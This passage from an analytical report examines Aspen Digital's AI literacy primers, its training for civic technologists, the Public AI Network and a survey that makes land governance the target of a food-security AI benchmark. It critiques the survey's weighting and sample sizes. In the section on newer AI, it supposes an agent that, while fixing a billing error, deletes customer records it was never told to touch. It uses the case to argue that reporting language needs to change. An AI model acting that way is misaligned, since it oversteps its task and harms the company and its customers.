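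Aspen Digital's elections work also covered deepfakes, but Cavello seems to have had little or no part in it. Aspen Digital's *Launching the A.I. Elections Initiative* announced an effort to protect the 2024 US elections from fraudulent messages and other uses of generative AI. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Elections Initiative* (2024) names Vivian Schiller, Aspen Digital's executive director, and Josh Lawson, a former Meta executive. According to the Aspen Institute, the initiative's advisory council wrote checklists on local voter suppression, influence operations in different languages and deepfakes of public figures. The 2024 retrospective by Cavello's team mentions none of this. After the vote, Latkowski and Schiller wrote in *The First AI Elections* that AI had "not exactly" been "the dog that didn't bark". *Don't Panic Yet*, a study from the Knight First Amendment Institute, is more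 critical of the predictions of disaster. One prediction it quotes, that anybody who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention, comes from a 2024 source from Aspen Digital, which itself teaches journalists to avoid hype.

### Technologists in city hall

Officials have a more immediate need to understand AI because companies are selling it to them. For *Tech to Government* (Bolla, 2024), Aspen Digital spent six months studying AI policies and interviewing people in state and local government and civil society. Shanthi Bolla wrote the report, and Cavello is among those thanked for their support.

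Most governments were still working out what role AI should play, if any. Some had no choice about using it, because suppliers were adding AI to products they already used. One chief information officer quoted in Aspen Digital's *Tech to Government* wanted staff who "understand the limits, the over-hype, and what doesn't work well". New York City had misjudged those limits with a chatbot for business owners that gave illegal advice.

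Layoffs in the technology industry had made experts easier to hire, and those who had moved into government told Bolla they wanted to contribute to their communities. Keeping them was harder than hiring them. "The shock factor is real," said a city official who had joined after 30 years in private companies. One big city's digital department worried that young recruits would burn out trying to get things through the bureaucracy.

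Aspen Digital and the Aspen Policy Academy offered a free, part-time online course. Aspen Digital's *Rising Civic AI Leaders* describes three months of training in policy writing, public speaking, identifying who has a stake in a decision, and defining a workable solution. The course also introduces participants to mentors and to each other, since a new recruit may be the only technologist in the department. The Aspen Institute's *Rising Civic AI Leaders* (2025) page lists that year's program as running from 18 September to 20 November.

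The program's page lists 21 people, including a state AI director in Maryland, a data scientist in Boston and the head of data for a prosecutor's office in Tennessee. Two list jobs in the private sector, one at Microsoft AI. Officials with this training can ask suppliers hard questions before a city signs a contract, which may protect residents more than any primer. But residents have a say only if those officials decide to consult them.

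### Reuse and understanding

Aspen Digital has good evidence that people use its materials. In its 2024 retrospective, Aspen Digital (2025) reports that the primers have reached nonprofit blogs, academic articles on journalism, Spanish-language news outlets, classrooms and Congress. Teachers praised the lesson plan, and a community college in New York State recommended it as curriculum. Aspen Digital also lists "shoutouts" for the Hall of Fame from the Federal Trade Commission, the education nonprofit Quill and the ACLU's chief technology officer. Their approval is weak evidence because all three organisations had winning entries.

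None of this shows that readers understood AI better or acted differently. The signs of success that Cavello described to Siegel Family Endowment in 2023 were also mostly about reuse. They hoped journalists would recommend the primers back to the team, argue about them in public and make their own versions. They also hoped to see less language that personifies AI in the news. That is a more demanding test because anyone could count such phrases before and after, but the retrospective includes no count.

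A fall in personification would show only that journalists had changed how they write. To find out whether the change affects readers, researchers could show one group a story in which an algorithm fires 500 workers and another group a story in which managers fire them, then ask both groups whom the workers should complain to. They could test the lesson plan with a similar comparison between classes.

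### Old warnings and newer AI

Aspen Digital (2026) still directed readers to the 2023 primers when it announced the winners of its latest AI reporting awards, run with the Online News Association. The awards have changed more than the primers and now honour whole articles or series. One winner, from Hearst Connecticut Media Group, has "AI boyfriends" in quotation marks in its title, which the old rubric allowed.

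In August 2026 the generative AI primer still described the tools on the market as "specialized in scope, not general-purpose". That was debatable in 2023 and is wrong now. By late 2026 a single model could write software, prove new mathematical results and work through long tasks as an agent. A reader who relied on the primer would underestimate what an employer or a government could do with such a model. *A.I. 101* defined artificial general intelligence as human-level ability or better in every domain, so its statement that no such system existed has held up better.

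At Aspen Digital's 2023 webinar, guest Alex Kotran, who ran the AI Education Project, recalled podcasts from six months earlier that put realistic AI video three to five years away. Kotran said new tools released that week had already produced it, and worried that nearly everyone was judging ChatGPT by its weaker free version. On this view, people might dismiss AI as a passing fad, and warnings about hype could encourage them to. The rubric's instruction to describe current capabilities guards against both hype and dismissal, but only if someone keeps the descriptions up to date.

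The formula about people using tools also needs revising. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a billing error, and the agent also deletes customer records that nobody told it to touch. "The company used an agent to delete records" would follow the formula but be false. An accurate reporter would write that the company gave the agent access to its records and that the agent deleted some of them.

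## Letting the public set the goals of AI research

A resident who understands AI can question a landlord or a city official, but by then someone has already decided what the technology should be good at. Since 2023 Cavello's team has tried to give the public a say in that decision, first through a movement for "public AI" and then through benchmarks, the fixed tests researchers use to measure and compare AI systems.

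Public AI means AI infrastructure that is accessible and accountable to the public and sustained as a public good. One example is CalCompute, a public computing facility that California legislated for in September 2025. Those governing it include labour organisations and public interest advocates.

The Public AI Network grew out of conversations in the summer of 2023 between Joshua Tan of Metagov, Nick Garcia of the advocacy group Public Knowledge and SJ Klein of the Concordance Project. According to Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* (2025), Cavello heard about the work through their seat on Metagov's board and began contributing. The Rockefeller Foundation then paid for Aspen Digital to help build the coalition. Over two years Aspen Digital brought together more than 150 people from over 100 organisations at five in-person meetings, including a launch at the Library of Congress in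 August 2024. It also ran weekly meetings for core members and helped write a white paper. Cavello hosted the network's first quarterly call in September 2025, and Aspen Digital's *Public AI Community Call* (2025) lists their short talk on benchmarks. By October the network had more than 350 members.

Aspen Digital found over 20 references to the white paper, but admits it struggled to track what came out of the meetings. Different members of the network work on access, accountability and long-term funding models. Cavello's team chose accountability, specifically who sets the research goals. A publicly owned computer doesn't settle that question, because its users can still pursue whatever the field already rewards.

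### How benchmarks steer research

*Intelligence in the Public Interest*, which Aspen Digital published in June 2025, starts with researchers' incentives. Benchmarks work like standardised tests. MS COCO, for example, is a collection of images that researchers use to test how well a model recognises objects, locates them and writes captions. Researchers work on what popular benchmarks measure because a high score is a quick way to show success, which helps them publish, win grants and get support for a laboratory.

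Researchers choose AI benchmarks without the public. Outsiders usually get involved later, for example by attacking a finished system to find its flaws ("red-teaming"). Aspen Digital's team interviewed a few dozen people who belong to, or work with, communities that AI is likely to affect. Teachers feared for their jobs, and an indigenous activist worried about exploitation but also wanted language support. Aspen Digital objects that many benchmarks reward headline-grabbing feats, such as passing the bar exam, or the imitation of human performance, rather than progress on concerns like these.

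Its remedy is to turn public needs into benchmarks, because developers already know how to work towards them. The team would find a neglected public problem and ask people who work on it which capabilities would help. Those people and AI researchers would then agree on requirements for a test. Later, developers would compete to build the datasets and metrics, and a panel from both fields would judge the results. Aspen Digital calls these "community-aligned" benchmarks.

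The account of incentives is convincing for benchmarks that are already popular. A good MS COCO score helps a career because other researchers know what it means. But a new test about hunger would begin with no audience, and no laboratory would have to use it. The plan also assumes that developers want to do good but don't know what the public needs. That is probably true of some academics looking for a problem, but a company that knows about hunger and expects to earn more from office software won't start working on hunger because someone has specified the problem better.

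Cavello had taken the idea to the United Nations that February. The UN was consulting on a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, which both followed from the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. In remarks published as *Making the Most of the Global Digital Compact* (Cavello, 2025), they linked cooperation on AI to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals for 2030 that all UN member states adopted in 2015. In the fuller text on Aspen Digital's site, Cavello argues that benchmarks and indicators could guide AI as the SDGs guide development. They wanted the dialogue to take input from groups such as the Collective Intelligence Project, so that the priorities would reflect a diverse global community.

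The SDGs are an awkward model because Aspen Digital itself describes them as behind schedule. Governments agreed on what to measure but then mostly missed the targets.

Aspen Digital's *Reimagining AI in the Wake of USAID* also makes a case to Americans. It calls for new metrics for evaluating, funding and improving AI, and argues that the US can still lead through helpful technology while its development funding shrinks. It presents international development as an investment in soft power while the US competes with China. This might persuade members of Congress who care little about food security abroad. But it gives the US its own reason to favour some goals over others, which is in tension with letting communities choose. Better metrics also can't replace food aid in the year a donor withdraws it.

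### Why food security

Aspen Digital chose Zero Hunger, the second UN Sustainable Development Goal, as the pilot. To choose, it asked which goals the public cares about most, which are furthest off track, where AI could help, and where few people are working on it.

For public priorities, it relied on a 2021 Ipsos poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries, in which ending hunger ranked first. A separate survey of 366 sustainability experts from 66 countries also ranked it highly. According to UN data, about 733 million people went hungry in 2023, and 2.33 billion faced moderate or severe food insecurity, 383 million more than in 2019. The Ipsos poll is now five years old and covered development goals in general. It supports the claim that people want less hunger, but not that they want AI researchers to work on it.

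The evidence for the research gap comes from a database of 13,592 AI projects related to the SDGs. About 490 projects, or 3.6 percent, addressed hunger, compared with 36 percent for industry and infrastructure and around 25 percent for health. An even split among the 17 goals would give each about 6 percent, so hunger is underrepresented, though less than it first appears. The database counts projects regardless of size and does not show how many benchmarks exist.

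The report gives two different figures for how many SDGs AI could help with. Its summary mentions an opportunity on "over half" of them, while the body finds high opportunity for "almost half". The body counts a goal only if it is off track and published evidence suggests AI could help. The summary may also include goals with moderate scores, or goals that are not off track. Aspen Digital doesn't explain the difference, but the hunger goal meets the criteria for both counts.

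In a 2024 UN survey of more than 120 experts from 38 countries, most did not expect AI to bring major progress on the SDGs soon. Among respondents from lower-income and lower-middle-income countries, 42 percent expected it never to have an impact. The survey is best read as a record of expectations in 2024, when AI was far less capable than it is today. The respondents may also have had doubts that better models would not resolve, such as whether villages would have the clinics and roads they need.

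### The *Feeding the Future* survey

From July to September 2025 the team surveyed people who work on food security. Francisco Jure, Eleanor Tursman and Cavello produced the resulting report, Aspen Digital's *Feeding the Future* (2026). They left AI out of the questions because they wanted to know what would help before anyone considered which tools were available. They told respondents to ignore whether a problem was currently solvable and how much technology could help (Aspen Digital, *Annex B*).

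First, 115 people ranked six challenges. The team grouped their answers by how the regions where they worked scored on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

| Challenge | Less developed regions | More developed regions | Most developed regions | No region given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and resource management | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Institutional capacity and governance | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
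| Nutrition and food utilisation | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Finance and risk management | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Labour, equity and inclusion | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Access and distribution | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Respondents then saw four strategies at a time, drawn from a list of 53, and picked the one they thought would help most with a given challenge. They answered five such questions about their own top challenge and five about another chosen at random. The final analysis used answers from 98 people.

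Aspen Digital's *Annex A* explains the scoring. A first-place ranking gave a challenge 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3 and so on. If three people ranked production first, first and third, it scored 2.33. Each strategy then received a score for every challenge in every regional group:

*strategy score = challenge score × (votes for the strategy ÷ times respondents saw it)*

The team split each person's one vote per challenge equally among the strategies they picked. It then multiplied each strategy's scores by a regional weight and added them up across all challenges and regions. The weights were 16.13 for the less developed regions, 6.57 for the more developed, 1.67 for the most developed and 3.32 for people who gave no region.

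The winner was "Promote inclusive land governance through participatory policy and legal processes", which means giving people such as small farmers a say in the rules on who may own and use land. Greater transparency in how governments run food systems came second, followed by savings and microcredit, a larger share of value for small farmers, and grants combined with cheap loans.

Respondents picked the five lowest-ranked strategies fewer than 50 times out of more than 380 showings, or less than 13 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice among four options. Better detection of financial fraud came last, although finding fraud is a familiar use of machine learning. This supports Aspen Digital's case for asking about needs first, because a team that began with what AI already does well might easily have started with fraud detection.

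However, the low figure partly reflects the survey's design. Respondents saw every strategy against every kind of challenge, and cheaper food transport doesn't fit a question about nutrition well. Aspen Digital acknowledges that governance and finance did well because they were broad enough to apply across its six challenges, while drip irrigation ranked highly for only one.

### How firm the result is

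The respondents skewed towards North America, and the survey was available only in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. Policy and governance was the most common area of expertise, listed by 49 people, so it isn't surprising that the respondents saw governance as the problem.

The regional weights only partly correct the geographic bias. In the published numbers, each weight is a group's share of food-insecure people multiplied by its number of respondents. The less developed regions have about 17 times as many food-insecure people as the most developed, but their weight is only about ten times as large. The challenge scores are sums, so they also grow with the number of respondents, which lowers the effective ratio further, to between five and six. Larger groups give steadier answers, but the weights were supposed to remove the bias caused by the size of the North American group.

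Another 40 people gave no region. Aspen Digital assumed that they worked in the same mix of places as everyone else, which implies an average of about 620 million food-insecure people. Its formula then divides this by three, apparently by mistake, so these respondents counted for much less than they should have under that assumption. This may have helped land governance win, because it wasn't in their top ten. But they ranked the six challenges much like people working in the richest regions did. If most of them work there, a low weight is reasonable.

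A more serious weakness is that each score rests on few choices. The regional rankings in the PDF edition of *Feeding the Future* place land governance first in the less developed regions, seventh in the more developed and sixth in the most developed. Its overall win therefore depends heavily on the less developed regions, which had 24 respondents. If all 24 answered ten questions, each strategy came up about 18 times. Random choice would give each strategy four or five picks, so two or three more could move one far up the list of 53. Neither the report nor its methodology annex gives a margin of error. Respondents were also told to answer "quickly and instinctively", and the team later discarded five people's answers for being too quick.

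The ranking of challenges is more reliable, since everyone ranked all six. Institutional capacity and governance came first or second in all four groups. But the ranking weakens one of the report's main claims. Aspen Digital observes that most AI projects on food security concern production, and suggests that the larger breakthroughs may lie elsewhere. Production came first in the two groups that together cover about 96 percent of the food-insecure people in the three regional clusters, so AI developers may already be working on the right challenge for those regions.

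The respondents worked for NGOs, universities, companies and international organisations, none of which represents hungry people directly. Many had long experience, and some may have known hunger themselves, but the survey had no question about this. An agricultural adviser may know why a harvest failed without knowing which meals a family skipped. The Partnership on AI's early labour studies had a similar gap when they relied on managers to describe AI's effects on workers.

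### Turning land governance into a test

Suppose a district land office wants to fence off part of a common pasture. Herders use the land without holding title to it, and many can't read the official notice. A benchmark could contain several hundred such notices, with summaries that local experts wrote in the herders' languages. It would measure how accurately an AI model explains what each household could lose.

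That capability would be useful to measure, but the score wouldn't show whether the office holds a hearing or changes its plan afterwards. An office could use a model with a perfect score to write clear notices about a decision it had already made.

Aspen Digital accepts that some problems don't suit benchmarks. It distinguishes benchmarks, which guide developers while they build a model, from impact assessments, which examine the model's effects after release. Yet in the same report it promises benchmarks that measure success by "impact on" the SDGs. A test that developers run before release can at best measure a capability that might lead to such an impact.

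There is some evidence that locally written standards can be turned into tests for AI tools. Reboot Democracy, a blog on technology and government, describes UbuntuGuard, a benchmark that checks whether AI tools comply with local norms. It is built from policies that 155 African experts developed, and it covers ten languages and six countries. UbuntuGuard tests only the tools, and the institutions that use them are much harder to test.

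In land policy, a conference paper by Golinelli explores whether land movements could repurpose global benchmarking to advance human rights and participation. Golinelli thinks such measures can serve progressive policy, although many critics argue that they present political choices as neutral technical ones. A benchmark of that kind would put pressure on the land office itself, rather than on AI developers as Aspen Digital's would.

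A lack of data is a further obstacle. HLPE-FSN, the expert panel that advises the UN's Committee on World Food Security, warns that places with little local data are often places where food security is under threat, such as the Sahel. Benchmarks are easiest to build where good records exist, so a benchmark could reward models for working well in the districts that need the least help.

### Whether participation changes anything

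Tina Park, who led the Partnership on AI's guidance on participation, warned in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for 'More Inclusive' AI...* that consultation can become "ethics-washing". Park (2025) argues that, without advocates for social equity, it can lend "a veneer of social good" to harmful technology. Participants may also feel they have wasted their time if nobody uses their contributions. Park argues that a good process depends on how organisers treat people, who holds power and what results from it.

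Aspen Digital's survey does reasonably well on the last point so far, because its top strategy became the focus of the next stage. It is harder to say the same about power, because Aspen Digital had already chosen hunger as the subject and AI as the means, and respondents couldn't reject either. Leaving AI out of the questions avoided steering people towards fashionable tools, but it also gave a food policy expert who thought AI was the wrong remedy no place to say so. The result still became a goal for AI research.

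Some people who work on farming want a larger role than the survey gave them. *No one has to lose*, by the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, recounts a food security forum in June 2026 where the agricultural research organisation argued for designing inclusive AI governance with farmers, not for them. In *Farming in the Dark*, Vogliano, an anthropologist and farmer at the campaign organisation ETC Group, goes further and questions who controls AI in agriculture and whose knowledge it favours. Vogliano worries about people handing decisions about nature to companies' opaque algorithms. Farmers who share that concern might not want a better benchmark.

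Cavello's case for the project is conditional. In the March 2026 interview reprinted in Aspen Digital's *Reboot* (2026), they say of the many claims that AI will vastly improve the world, "I would love for that to be true." Their team takes those claims "at face value" and asks how to help people who want a better world focus on the problems that matter most. Cavello also points out that hunger persists despite the technology already available.

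This is a good answer to critics who expect companies to keep spending on AI regardless, since some of that money may as well go towards reducing hunger. It is less persuasive to someone who has a fixed aid budget and could pay for land office staff instead. HLPE-FSN finds that AI amplifies the capacity institutions already have, and that where capacity is absent, "no digital tool alone can supply it". The survey's respondents put weak institutions near the top of their list, so AI may help least in the places they worry about most. Aspen Digital nevertheless says it believes technology "will be essential", a claim its survey was not designed to test.

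### The 2026 working group

In 2026 Aspen Digital convened AI researchers and food security specialists to work on land governance, the survey's top strategy. The web version of the January report had merged the top two strategies into one broad goal covering transparency, accountability and participation. Focusing on land governance alone makes the group's task more manageable, but the choice relies more heavily on that strategy's narrow lead in the survey.

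In late November, Aspen Digital's *AI for Food Security Working Group* page listed 48 people, including Cavello, Tursman and Heila Precel, who handled research and facilitation. Members came from the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, Meta and several universities. Katya Klinova, who had worked with Cavello at the Partnership on AI, joined from the United Nations. At least two members worked for land rights organisations, the International Land Coalition and the Cadasta Foundation. The page listed no one as representing a farmers' union or a group of landless people.

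In its nomination form, Aspen Digital described the task as "developing criteria for AI benchmarks" and asked each member for about ten hours of work between April and September, enough to comment on drafts and attend a few meetings. Nearly two months after that period ended, the group's page described its contribution as still to come and presented no criteria, dataset or finished benchmark. Under the 2025 plan, developers would build the actual test in the public contest after the criteria were agreed.
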